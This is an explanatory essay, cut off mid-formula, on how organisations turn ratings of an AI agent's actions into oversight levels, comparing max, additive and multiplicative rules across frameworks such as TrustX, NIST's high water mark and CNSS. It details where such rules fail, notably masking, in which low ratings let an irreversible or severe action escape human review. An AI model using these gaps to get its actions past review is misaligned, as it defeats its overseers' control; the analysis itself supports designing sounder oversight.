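# Combining reversibility, consequence and novelty ratings into oversight levels for AI agents

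## What is being rated, and what does an oversight level decide?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over several steps and acts on other systems. It may edit files, update a database, send messages or move money. The definition in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) stresses independent action with limited human oversight, while the one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) starts from an environment and the actions a system can take within it. Under either definition, an agent can make mistakes in what it does as well as in what it says, unlike a chatbot.

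Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide how closely to check what it does, and checking everything is rarely practical. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed 1,209 ordinary benchmark runs in which an agent made 8,761 tool calls, about seven per run. A person who had to approve each call would save little time by using the agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, likewise says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". Agents often act too fast for anyone to step in, and approval requests wear people out, which is why *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as a limited resource to ration.

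So organisations rate actions and focus on the ones with the worst ratings. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and actions that cross any further limits users set for themselves. In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos rated the tickets handled by an agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of ticket on the severity of a mistake, on reversibility, and on whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, were low in severity and fully reversible. The agent handles these alone, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. Another 30% were moderate in severity and partly reversible, and for these the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes production deployments and security changes.

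In all three of these tiers, the scores for severity and reversibility agree. Dayos's table has no row for a severe change that an engineer can reverse in seconds, or for a trivial one that nobody can undo. When the scores disagree, the organisation needs an aggregation rule, which turns several ratings of an action into one level of oversight. Published frameworks use quite different rules, and the choice matters most for actions whose ratings disagree.

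### The three ratings

Reversibility, consequence and novelty cover most of what oversight frameworks are meant to measure about a single action. Each can be graded from 1 to 4.

| Grade | Reversibility: how hard are the effects to undo? | Consequence: how much harm if the action goes wrong? | Novelty: how unfamiliar is the action or setting to this agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator can easily restore the earlier state | Trivial | Routine |
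| 2 | A known further step makes up for the action at limited cost | Limited | Familiar action, somewhat new setting |
| 3 | Recovery needs outside help or open-ended effort | Serious | Few close precedents |
| 4 | Nobody can undo the effects | Severe | Never tried |

The reversibility column roughly follows Waghmare and Sufi, who use five classes because they put actions with no outside effect in a separate class. The wording of the middle grades in all three columns is a matter of judgement, and an organisation would want to add its own examples to them.

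Reversibility is easy to grade wrongly, even though it looks like the easiest of the three to grade, because undoing an action does not necessarily undo its effects. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the operator must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A backup can meet the first condition but not the third. It can restore a deleted file, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a confidential document to people who have read it.

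Where exact restoration fails, compensation may still be possible. The idea comes from 1980s database research on long transactions that a system could no longer simply cancel. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply it to agents and count a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. They reserve "irreversible" for cases such as a settled payment or the deletion of unique data without a backup. Waghmare and Sufi, by contrast, class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The disagreement probably matters less than it seems, because a correction does not work for every email. It repairs one that gave the wrong meeting time but not one that leaked a customer's medical history. The grade therefore has to describe the effect at stake, which cannot be determined from the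 tool's name ("send email") alone.

Even a good undo works only under certain conditions. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the researchers then restored the file from a saved copy. This erased both the agent's edit and the second writer's work in all four test files. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit. An action that deserves a 1 at first may therefore deserve a 2 or a 3 once other people have built on it. An organisation also cannot assume that its agent software provides the undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability in the field, and finds that undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

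The consequence rating measures the harm of a mistake before anyone has undone anything. Raters must take care to keep it separate from reversibility, because many frameworks combine the two. IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that determine impact, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) includes recoverability in its formula for severity. If a rater lowers an action's consequence rating because the action is easy to reverse, and then also gives it a low reversibility grade, the rater has counted the same fact twice.

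Unlike the reversibility and consequence ratings, the novelty rating stands in for a probability of error that nobody has measured. Being new does not make an action harmful, but it means the agent's past performance gives little information about how often it will get that action wrong. IMDA's table of risk factors does not include novelty. Its likelihood factors are the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to external systems, and reliance on outside providers. But two of IMDA's recommendations do concern unfamiliar actions. It recommends human approval for atypical behaviour, and refusal by default when an agent attempts a new kind of action for which no approval policy exists. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) builds a similar caution into the agent itself, with an algorithm that assigns negative value to situations for which the agent has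 no learned model.

No standard fixes this trio, and close relatives are common:

- *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* sorts agents by autonomy, reversibility and "blast radius", the range of things a failure can reach.
- *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) grades those three as well, along with the agent's authority to act and its control over other agents, among others.
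- *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses consequence and reversibility, and adds the time available for review, the availability of an independent check, and exposure to attackers. It calls reversibility the most important of the five.
- *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) makes do with reversibility and impact.

Blast radius is mostly a way of estimating consequence. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without user involvement, and argue that developers can choose it separately from the agent's capabilities. For a single action, an oversight level is itself a choice about autonomy, so a rule that took autonomy as an input would be partly circular. Reversibility avoids this problem because it depends on the tool and how difficult rollback is in practice, whoever authorises the action, as Safin and Balta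 (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. Autonomy makes more sense as an input when an organisation is ranking whole agents to decide which ones its risk team should examine.

### The four oversight levels

The output of an aggregation rule is an oversight level, which fixes how much checking the action receives.

1. **Logged only.** The agent acts, and the system keeps a record that someone can consult if a problem comes up.
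2. **Sampled review afterwards.** A person regularly reads through a selection of completed actions, as at Dayos.
3. **An automated check that can block.** Software tests the action against fixed limits or a monitoring model before it takes effect. Another of IMDA's case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. The human resources director declares a ceiling for the monthly bank transfer, and a hardware-based check stops any action outside the declared limits.
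4. **Approval by a person first.** Nothing happens until someone with the authority to refuse has agreed.

Some organisations forbid certain actions, as Dayos does with production deployments. Such a ban is a decision about what the agent is for, and it lies outside the scale.

People who work with agents already move between these options informally. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners set limits in advance, follow the agent as it works or look over the result, depending on risk, the task's importance, trust and time pressure. An explicit level replaces that judgement with something colleagues can inspect and argue about.

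The largest step on the scale is between levels 2 and 3. At levels 1 and 2 the check comes after the action, so it can limit the damage only if some of the effects can still be undone. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that review after the fact is not enough on its own for irreversible actions when the irreversibility would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an exchange as "notification rather than control" if the agent asks after the irreversible step has already happened. Later review is still useful in such cases because it can reveal a fault that would otherwise recur in later actions.

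Level 4 is the strictest on paper, but its strictness in practice depends on the reviewer. A careful automated limit on payments may well catch more than a tired manager. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives credit for human oversight only if someone has measured it by planting errors under a realistic workload and the reviewer can block or reverse the action.

### Seven cases

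An action's profile is its three grades, in the order reversibility, consequence, novelty. These seven actions are invented but ordinary, and rules tend to treat their profiles differently.

| Case | Action | Profile | Main reason for the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Edit a file on a version-controlled branch | (1,1,1) | The earlier version is on record and little depends on the file |
| B | Send a $20 refund that the company cannot recall | (4,1,1) | The money is gone, but it is only $20 |
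| C | Change a production traffic setting with a tested rollback | (1,4,1) | An error could take the service down, and the old setting is quick to restore |
| D | Try a new tool in a sandbox | (1,1,4) | The agent has never used the tool, but the isolated environment contains any mistake |
| E | Run the routine deletion of the only copy of old customer records | (4,4,1) | An error destroys data for good, in a job the agent does regularly |
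| F | Move customer accounts to a new system | (3,3,3) | Recovery is laborious, the harm serious and precedents few |
| G | Message a customer list with an unfamiliar tool | (4,2,4) | Nobody can unsend the messages, and the agent has not used the tool before |

Any sensible rule will let A proceed without intervention. B, C and D each have one 4, on a different dimension, so they are the clearest test of whether a single 4 should be enough to require strict oversight. E has two 4s, offset only by its low novelty rating. F has no 4s, but most managers would still want to hear about it beforehand.

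C's reversibility grade of 1 is fair only if someone notices the fault quickly, because restoring the setting does not restore the sales that the company lost while its site was down. R-BED addresses this by putting a case in either of its top two consequence classes into tier T1 if harm might begin before detection.

B, E and G match IMDA's three examples of irreversible actions that need approval: making payments, permanently deleting data and sending communications. Read literally, that guidance requires a person to approve the $20 refund. But the same document also describes a way of working in which the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The two passages use different aggregation rules, because irreversibility alone decides in the first, while a small consequence can offset it in the second.

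### Three families of rule

Under a max rule, the highest single rating sets the level. Under a compensatory rule, a low rating on one dimension can offset a high rating on another, as in a sum, an average or a product. *Recursive Governance* (2026), for example, multiplies an agent's impact by its autonomy and adds a weighted term for its access to tools. Under a lexicographic rule, the organisation ranks the dimensions, and a lower-ranked one counts only when the higher-ranked ones tie, just as the second letter affects alphabetical order only when the first letters match.

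These families rely on different properties of the numbers. Grades from 1 to 4 form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the grades but not the size of the steps between them. A consequence of 4 is worse than a consequence of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding the grades treats the steps as equal anyway. Case B then totals 6 and case F totals 9, so F looks riskier. If the organisation had labelled its top grade 10 instead of 4, B would total 12 against F's 9 and would look riskier, even though the order of the grades and the facts about both actions would be the same.

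The max rule still ranks B above F after that relabelling, because B's highest grade is higher than F's under both sets of labels. It requires grades to be comparable across dimensions, so whoever writes the definitions has to make a 3 for novelty as worrying as a 3 for consequence. A lexicographic rule uses only the order of grades within each dimension, but it requires a strict ranking of the dimensions.

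The natural standard for judging these rules independently is expected loss, the probability of an error multiplied by the harm that remains after any undoing. A rule under-protects an action when it gives less oversight than the expected loss and the effort of checking justify, and over-protects it when it gives more. Every simple rule will misjudge some actions, so a single misjudged action is only a weak objection. The failure is systematic when it affects a whole class of profiles, for example if a rule sends every low-consequence, familiar but irreversible action to a human approver, or requires only a log entry for every routine deletion because the agent has done it many times before.

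## What happens when the highest single rating sets the level?

Under the max rule, an action with the profile (r, c, n) gets the level max(r, c, n), so a single 4 means the action requires human approval, whatever the other two ratings are.

| Case | Action | Profile | Level under the max rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Edit a version-controlled file | (1,1,1) | 1 |
| B | Send a $20 refund | (4,1,1) | 4 |
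| C | Change a production traffic setting | (1,4,1) | 4 |
| D | Try a new tool in a sandbox | (1,1,4) | 4 |
| E | Delete the only copy of old records | (4,4,1) | 4 |
| F | Move customer accounts to a new system | (3,3,3) | 3 |
| G | Message a customer list with an unfamiliar tool | (4,2,4) | 4 |

Five of the seven actions now need a person's approval beforehand. That seems right for E, because an error would permanently destroy data and approval takes only a few minutes of someone's time.

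The max rule's result for the refund (B) is harder to defend. If the agent wrongly pays one refund in a hundred, the expected loss is 20 cents per refund, less than the cost of a minute of most reviewers' time. The rule requires too much oversight for B and for every other small, familiar action that nobody can undo. It also requires a person to approve the sandbox trial (D), although companies build sandboxes so that agents can try things without supervision. The traffic setting (C) is a closer call, because a bad setting could cost a busy site a lot of money before anyone restores the old one.

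The max rule can be too lax as well as too cautious. It gives F, moving customer accounts, an automated check, while the $20 refund gets a human reviewer. Under this rule, three 3s count for no more than one, so F gets the same level as an action with the profile (3,1,1). An automated check also suits F badly because someone has to write the check's limits in advance, and there are few precedents to base them on.

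The rule has practical advantages. A rater who finds one 4 can stop there, and anyone can see which rating set the level. Adding dimensions with low ratings to the form can't offset a 4, as it could if the ratings were averaged.

### Counting the profiles

Three ratings from 1 to 4 allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. A profile stays below level 4 only if all three ratings are 3 or lower, which is true of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 profiles. The other 37, or 58%, are at level 4. By the same reasoning, 19 profiles are at level 3, 7 are at level 2, and only (1,1,1) is at level 1.

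With d dimensions of g grades each, the share of possible profiles that reach the top tier is 1 − ((g − 1)/g)^d, which grows quickly as dimensions are added. Twelve dimensions of three grades allow 531,441 profiles, of which only 4,096 contain no top grade. Over 99% of the possible profiles therefore reach the top tier, and only the profile with the lowest grade on every dimension is in the bottom tier.

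These are counts of possible profiles, not of real deployments. Real actions are not spread evenly across the profiles, and an organisation may find that most of its agents' actions are rated (1,1,1). At Dayos, for instance, most of the IT tickets were low on both severity and irreversibility. Ratings also tend to correlate across dimensions. An agent that can only read public documents will probably get low ratings on most of them.

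In real deployments too, adding a dimension to a max rule can raise an action's level but never lower it. If 5% of actions get the top grade on each dimension, and the dimensions are independent, then 14% of actions reach the top level with three dimensions and 46% with twelve. A risk committee that adds a dimension each time someone raises a reasonable new concern will move more work to the top level without deciding to.

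### The TrustX framework

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which Hannah Liu, Rhea Saxena and Shiv Asthana of the Responsible AI Institute published in July 2026, applies a max rule to twelve dimensions. It classifies whole agents instead of single actions. A rater grades the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each of these:

- autonomy, the scope of its decisions, and how far its actions feed into one another over time ("temporal coupling")
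- its authority to act, the systems it can reach, and its control over other agents
- blast radius and reversibility
- how long its memory persists, and how sensitive its data is
- the risk from accumulating data, and the number of paths by which data can leave

The rater also places the agent on the five-level autonomy scale of Feng and colleagues, which runs from an agent that acts only on command (L1) to one that its user can only observe (L5). The tier then follows from three conditions:

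- **High** if any dimension has a 3, or if the autonomy level is L5.
- **Medium** if the highest grade is 2, or if the average grade is at least 1.5. Levels L3 and L4 also lift borderline cases from low to medium.
- **Low** if every dimension has a 1 and the average is below 1.5.

Liu and colleagues call this a "critical dimension" approach and designed it so that lower grades cannot offset a high one. Similarly, they assign a system of several agents the highest tier of any member. They keep the average, arguing that it helps separate medium from low.

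The average in Liu and colleagues' conditions never changes an agent's tier. Twelve 1s average 1, so an average of 1.5 requires at least one grade of 2 or more, and any agent with such a grade is already medium or high. Apart from the separate autonomy scale, the highest single grade therefore determines the tier.

They illustrate it with seven types of agent, scoring a typical configuration of each:

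| Agent type | Dimensions graded 3 | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | Autonomy, temporal coupling, memory, data sensitivity | 2.33 | High |
| Tool-using agent | System reach, data exit paths | 2.08 | High |
| Physical agent, such as a vehicle or robot | Autonomy, authority to act, blast radius, reversibility | 1.92 | High |
| Decision support system | Data sensitivity | 1.42 | High |
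| Transaction agent | None | 1.25 | Medium |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete only) | None | 1.17 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | None | 1.17 | Medium |

Four types are high, three are medium and none is low. That is far from the 99% in the count of profiles, but the bottom tier is still empty because the rubric gives a 2 both for memory that lasts one session and for access to internal data. A question-answering bot that remembers the start of the conversation therefore cannot be low-risk. The autocomplete tool can't be either, although its suggestions have no effect until a developer accepts them.

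Liu and colleagues defend the approach with the example of decision support systems, which only advise a person who makes the final decision. The type averages below 1.5, but some of these systems work with regulated medical or financial data, so it gets one rating of 3, which puts the whole type in the high tier. Liu and colleagues are right that an average would hide the 3, but it is less clear that the high tier's controls suit these systems. They include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may include approval by the company's board. A clinical advice tool with sensitive data ends up in the same tier as a surgical robot, although it probably mainly needs good data protection.

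The entry for transaction agents looks like a mistake. Liu and colleagues define these agents by their ability to execute financial or commercial actions, such as purchases and payments. Their rubric gives a 3 on authority to act for "full transaction execution authority" and a 1 for agents that only read or advise, yet they score transaction agents as a 1. By that wording the score should be a 3, which would move transaction agents to the high tier and put five of the seven types there. The same correction would raise their average only from 1.25 to 1.42. Under a max rule, one mistaken 3 is enough to put an agent in the top tier. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation.

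They also anticipate the objection that the rule is too strict. Their example is ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features. They credit it with drastically improving clinical efficiency, and a strict framework might have discouraged its use. They reply that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". They argue that flagging such properties early gives developers time to build guardrails, and that products built without regard for governance will not survive once binding laws arrive.

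This argument supports making every high grade visible more strongly than it supports putting every agent with a high grade in the same tier. A company could refer an agent graded 3 for data sensitivity to its privacy team without asking the board to approve it. And if most agents land in the top tier, the tier does little to help a risk team decide which to examine first. The argument is strongest where each dimension describes a separate harm, because a low grade on one then does not reduce the harm from another. Reversibility is different, since an irreversible action does damage only if it is also a mistake that matters.

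### Escalating if any condition holds

Many designers of agent systems use a max rule without giving any grades. They list conditions and require a person's approval if any one of them is true. This is a max rule on yes/no ratings, because if yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the maximum is 1 exactly when at least one answer is yes. The four-grade version can also be written as any-condition rules. An action gets level 4 if any rating is 4, at least level 3 if any rating is 3 or more, and at least level 2 if any rating is 2 or more.

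*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which a person supervises agents that browse the web, handle files and write code. Its approval prompt has a language model consider whether each proposed action could cause irreversible changes or take complex steps to undo, and whether it could affect other users or outside parties in any impactful way. If either is true, the user has to approve the action. Under this test, the refund in case B would need approval, but the sandbox trial in case D would not, because the test doesn't consider novelty.

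One condition in such a list can make another redundant, just as the highest grade makes the average redundant in the TrustX framework. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) escalate an action when it is prohibited outright, when it is irreversible, or when the agent is unsure whether the rules permit it. They test this on a supermarket supply chain system, where one rule requires human confirmation for every irreversible action, with purchase orders given as an example, and another requires human approval for orders above $10,000. Both rules apply to the $45,000 order in their test case, which a manager reviews and approves. But the first rule would also send a $50 order to a person, so the $10,000 threshold makes no difference unless "confirmation" is meant to be a lighter check than "approval". IMDA's guidance has the same tension between requiring approval for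 all payments and requiring it only for large ones.

These rules let the reviewer see exactly why a request arrived, and Bandara and colleagues make good use of this strength. Each escalation message describes the intended action, names the rules that triggered the escalation and gives the agent's reasoning.

The prompt in *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark for deciding when background agents should stop and ask, shows how hard it is to keep such a list short. The prompt is meant to limit interruptions, and it states that reaching the point of committing an action is not enough reason to involve a person. The agent should ask only if the step is external, destructive, sensitive, costly, low-confidence, conflicting, suspect, protected, or hard to reverse outside the agent's workspace. It may continue only if none of these nine conditions applies, so 511 of the 512 possible combinations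 of answers require the agent to ask a person. This is again a count of combinations rather than how often each one occurs, and ordinary work inside the workspace may well meet none of the conditions.

The last of the nine conditions applies only when reversibility is low and the action is outside the workspace. Designers can make an any-condition rule less strict by adding a second requirement like this. If the condition were "irreversible and over $100", the refund in case B would go through without a reviewer. But the rule would no longer be a max rule on the original ratings, because a small consequence would offset irreversibility.

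Designers can also write exceptions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes an "approval gate" that checks each action against a list of forbidden actions, then against a list of actions that may proceed automatically, and sends everything else to a person. A company could put small refunds on the list of automatic approvals. The gate blocks safe actions if its categories are too broad, but categories that are too narrow are a burden to maintain.

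### The high water mark

The US government has used a max rule, called the "high water mark", for its information systems for about two decades. The rule comes from two standards by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The earlier standard, FIPS 199, is NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). Agencies use it to rate each system on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each rating is low if a loss would have a limited adverse effect, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. Most systems hold several types of information, so on each of the three measures the agency gives the system the highest rating of any type it holds.

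NIST's 2004 standard, which it still lists as final, gives the example of a power plant's control system. Losing the confidentiality of the system's sensor data would have no impact, but losing the data's integrity or availability would have a high impact. Its administrative information is rated low on all three. The system starts with the higher rating in each category, which is low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate because a breach could disclose information about the system itself.

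FIPS 200, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), reduces the three ratings to one by again taking the highest. The power plant's system is high-impact, and the managers' more realistic view of confidentiality doesn't change that. Of the 27 possible combinations of ratings, 19 are high-impact, 7 are moderate-impact and one is low-impact. The overall level determines which of the three sets of security controls in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) the agency starts from. The agency can then add or remove controls to suit the system.

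NIST justifies the high water mark by arguing that, in most cases, a compromise of one of the three objectives ends up affecting the others. For example, a stolen administrator password starts as a loss of confidentiality, but the thief can use it to alter records or shut the system down.

That justification does not transfer well to ratings of agent actions. Being irreversible does not make the consequences of a $20 refund severe. Novelty is a partial exception. When an agent uses a tool for the first time, raters may misjudge how much harm it could do or how easily they could undo that harm, so a 4 for novelty is some reason to distrust low ratings for consequence and reversibility. NIST's three scales also all measure the size of the adverse effect, so a "high" for integrity is comparable to a "high" for availability. The agent ratings measure different things, and it is much less obvious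 that "never tried" is as bad as "severe".

NIST's two standards do not cover national security systems, for which the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) writes the rules. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), also known as CNSSI 1253, adopts the three ratings of FIPS 199 but rejects the final step of FIPS 200. CNSS still takes the highest rating across information types within each objective, but it keeps the three results separate and specifies which objectives each control protects. A system rated moderate for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and high for availability therefore needs the controls for high availability but not those for high confidentiality.

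According to CNSS, keeping the ratings separate makes the choice of controls more specific and leaves less to adjust afterwards. Its *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014) had already rejected the high water mark, in which the highest single rating sets the level, for the sake of "granularity".

CNSS, which is responsible for some of the government's most sensitive systems, concluded that a single highest rating discards information it needs. This doesn't reflect a preference for weaker security, since the CNSS baselines assume that insider threats exist and that sophisticated attackers may already be inside the systems. NIST's baselines address neither. CNSS also forbids officials to change a system's ratings because they want stricter or looser controls. Officials must instead adjust the controls directly and document why.

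An organisation that deploys agents can follow CNSS wherever a safeguard addresses one dimension. Backups make actions easier to reverse, spending caps limit the consequences, and sandbox trials reduce novelty. But a human reviewer either looks at the refund beforehand or does not, so the organisation still has to combine the three ratings into one level to decide where its reviewers should spend their time.

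## What happens when ratings are added, averaged or multiplied?

A compensatory rule turns a profile (r, c, n) into one score and compares it with a set of cut-offs. The simplest version is a weighted sum, w₁r + w₂c + w₃n, where each weight sets how much a grade on that dimension counts. An average is the same sum divided by the total weight, so it ranks actions in the same order. With equal weights, one grade less on novelty always offsets one grade more on consequence. That isn't always true if the ratings are multiplied (r × c × n), because the effect of a one-grade change then depends on the starting grade. Going from 2 to 1 halves the score, while going from 4 to 3 cuts it by only a quarter.

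The sum rule used from here on gives the three ratings equal weight. Totals of 3 to 5 give level 1 (logged only), 6 and 7 give level 2 (sampled review afterwards), 8 and 9 give level 3 (an automated check), and 10 to 12 give level 4 (human approval beforehand).

| Case | Action | Profile | Total | Sum rule | Max rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Edit a version-controlled file | (1,1,1) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
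| B | Send a $20 refund | (4,1,1) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| C | Change a production traffic setting | (1,4,1) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| D | Try a new tool in a sandbox | (1,1,4) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| E | Delete the only copy of old records | (4,4,1) | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| F | Move customer accounts to a new system | (3,3,3) | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| G | Message a customer list with an unfamiliar tool | (4,2,4) | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The results for the refund (B) and the sandbox trial (D) are much better than under the max rule. An occasional audit suits a payment with an expected loss of 20 cents. The traffic setting (C) probably gets too little oversight, because reviewing a sample of changes next week will not prevent an outage today. The deletion (E) also loses its human reviewer, because its novelty rating of 1 keeps the total at 9.

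The sum rule puts 10, 22, 22 and 10 of the 64 possible profiles at levels 1 to 4, whereas the max rule puts 37 at level 4. With these cut-offs, the sum rule gives 48 profiles a lower level than the max rule does and the other 16 the same level. Three 3s add up to only 9, so every profile that the sum rule puts at level 4 has at least one 4. But 27 of the 37 profiles with a 4 end up below level 4, and nine of those get only sampled review.

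An organisation could lower the top cut-off to 9. Both E and F would then go to a person, and B, C and D would stay at level 2, which is close to what most managers would want. But level 4 would hold 20 profiles instead of 10, including (4,1,4), an irreversible action that the agent has never tried and that could do only trivial harm. With equal weights, no cut-off can separate that action from E, because both total 9. Doubling the weight on consequence would separate them, because the action would then total 10 and E would total 13.

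### How low ratings hide a high one

E is an example of masking, in which low ratings pull the score down until a severe rating no longer affects the decision. Masking can easily occur with the Agentic Risk Score, which Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) propose for financial systems in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*. They grade a system from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and "policy mutability", meaning how often its decision rules change while it is in use. The score is the average of these four grades, weighted as each institution chooses. A score of 2.5 or more makes a set of engineering controls mandatory, including a monitor for changes in behaviour and a kill switch.

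With equal weights, the four grades average at least 2.5 only if they total at least 10 out of 12. Only 15 of the 81 possible combinations reach that total, and a system with two 1s cannot reach it even if its other two grades are 3s.

One of Aldridge and Krawciw's examples falls into this gap. The hedge fund Situational Awareness had borrowed heavily to bet on companies that build AI infrastructure. By their account, margin calls in July 2026 forced it to sell all its public shares, and its assets fell from about $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks. They grade it 1 for autonomy, because people chose every position, 2 to 3 for reversibility, 3 for blast radius and 1 for mutability. Even with the higher reversibility grade, the equal-weight average is (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 2.0, below the threshold of 2.5. To reach the threshold, an institution would have to put at least three-quarters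 of the total weight on reversibility and blast radius.

The low score would have made no practical difference because, as Aldridge and Krawciw point out, controls designed for a trading model are of no use to a fund that people run by hand. The example is still a fair test of the formula, and the mutability grade is the most awkward part. Aldridge and Krawciw think the fund's mistake was to hold its thesis too steadily while the market turned. The formula lowers the score for that steadiness because it counts a system that rarely changes as safer.

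Aldridge and Krawciw warn that a score built only from autonomy and mutability would make the fund look safer than another of their examples, a strategy that trades on a language model's representation of the news. But the full four-part score can do this too if the weights are equal. The news strategy's grades, at the top of the ranges they give, are 2, 2, 3 and 2, which average 2.25. They also say this strategy needs the mandatory controls under any weighting that gives "material weight" to blast radius or vendor dependency. That looks wrong on their own numbers, because vendor dependency is not one of the four dimensions, and the weighted average of these grades reaches 2.5 only if blast radius has at least half of the total weight.

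A formula like this also depends on every scale running in the same direction. Aldridge and Krawciw give a payments-fraud agent a 1 for reversibility because a customer whose payment it wrongly declines suffers harm that nobody can undo. Yet they give the hedge fund a 2 to 3 because its positions were hard to unwind. The fraud agent would get a 3 if it were graded in the same direction as the fund. Its average would then be between 2.5 and 3.0, and the controls would be mandatory. With the 1, its average is between 2.0 and 2.5, and the controls probably won't apply. The max rule would put this agent in the top class either way, because it has a 3 for autonomy.

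Masking gets easier as the number of dimensions grows. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) averages over many dimensions and over the contexts in which an action might take place. A language model scores each pair of a context and a dimension from 0 to 1, and people can refine the scores. The action's gamma score is the weighted average of these scores, multiplied by 100. Under the paper's sample thresholds, an action with a gamma below 30 goes ahead automatically, and one above 60 goes to a person. Suppose ten dimensions count equally, and an action scores 1 on two of them and 0.1 on the other eight. Its gamma is 28, so it proceeds without review despite the worst possible score on two dimensions.

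The choice of weights can have the same effect. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as an example, giving 50% of the weight to core dimensions from general AI governance frameworks (including fairness and privacy), 40% to dimensions specific to the field, and 10% to risks specific to the action. An organisation that counted irreversibility among the action-specific risks could never escalate an action for irreversibility alone, because those risks contribute at most 10 points out of 100.

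They offer a partial remedy, which is to report how unevenly the risk is spread. Their concentration measure is 200 times the weighted standard deviation of the scores, and it runs from 0 to 100. The action with two 1s has a concentration of 72. They recommend a targeted review of the outliers when the average is low and the spread is high, which would catch this action. But their sample thresholds use only the average, so an organisation would also have to choose a cut-off for the concentration. It would then be reviewing some actions because of their highest scores, which is close to using a max rule.

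### Products and mixed formulas

*Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, multiplies four grades: the system's criticality to the business, its autonomy, its access permissions and its "impact radius" (the most harm that one failure could plausibly do). The scoring key runs from 1 to 3, although the text also mentions a five-point scale. A tool that suggests marketing content gets four 1s, for a score of 1. An agent that can change access policies in a live system gets 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, though the document gives the score as 48.

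The Alliance considers it an advantage that small improvements to guardrails or permissions can greatly reduce the score. Lowering any one grade from 3 to 2 cuts the score by a third, whatever the other grades are. But multiplying also increases the effect of double counting. The Alliance treats rollback as a reason to lower both the autonomy grade and the impact grade, so one good undo function could take both from 3 to 2 and cut the score by more than half.

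Multiplying grades can hide a high one, just as adding them can. *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, a secondary summary, describes a version of the Alliance's method with grades from 1 to 4, in which scores up to 6 are low-risk, 7 to 24 medium and 25 or more high. If that is right, a system with one 4 and three 1s scores 4, which is low-risk, and one with two 4s and two 1s scores 16, which is only medium.

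*Recursive Governance* both multiplies and adds ratings. Its score is 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools, with impact graded from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. Each tool adds between 0.5 points, if it only reads internal data, and 5 points, if it can make irreversible changes, up to a maximum tool score of 20. The cap keeps an agent that can only read documents from ranking near the top merely because it has 60 sources, as it could under a plain sum.

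The formula gives irreversibility little weight, though. One wire-transfer tool adds 2 points to the final score, as many as ten connections to an internal database. An agent with one irreversible tool, an impact of 10 (the grade for direct write access to a trading system) and an autonomy of 2 scores 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14. Scores under 15.2 fall in the lowest tier, where the agent needs only checks on the distribution of its outputs before it can run. An autonomy of 2 means that a person may step in, but the action goes ahead after a timeout. If nobody is watching when the timeout ends, the trade happens just as it would at an autonomy of 5, which would raise the score to 32 and put the agent in the top tier.

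OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a formula that rules out one kind of masking. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), the subject of Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, came out in March 2026. It starts from a flaw's rating on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual 0-to-10 scale for software flaws. It then adds an uplift for the agent in which the flaw sits:

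uplift = (10 − CVSS rating) × (sum of ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

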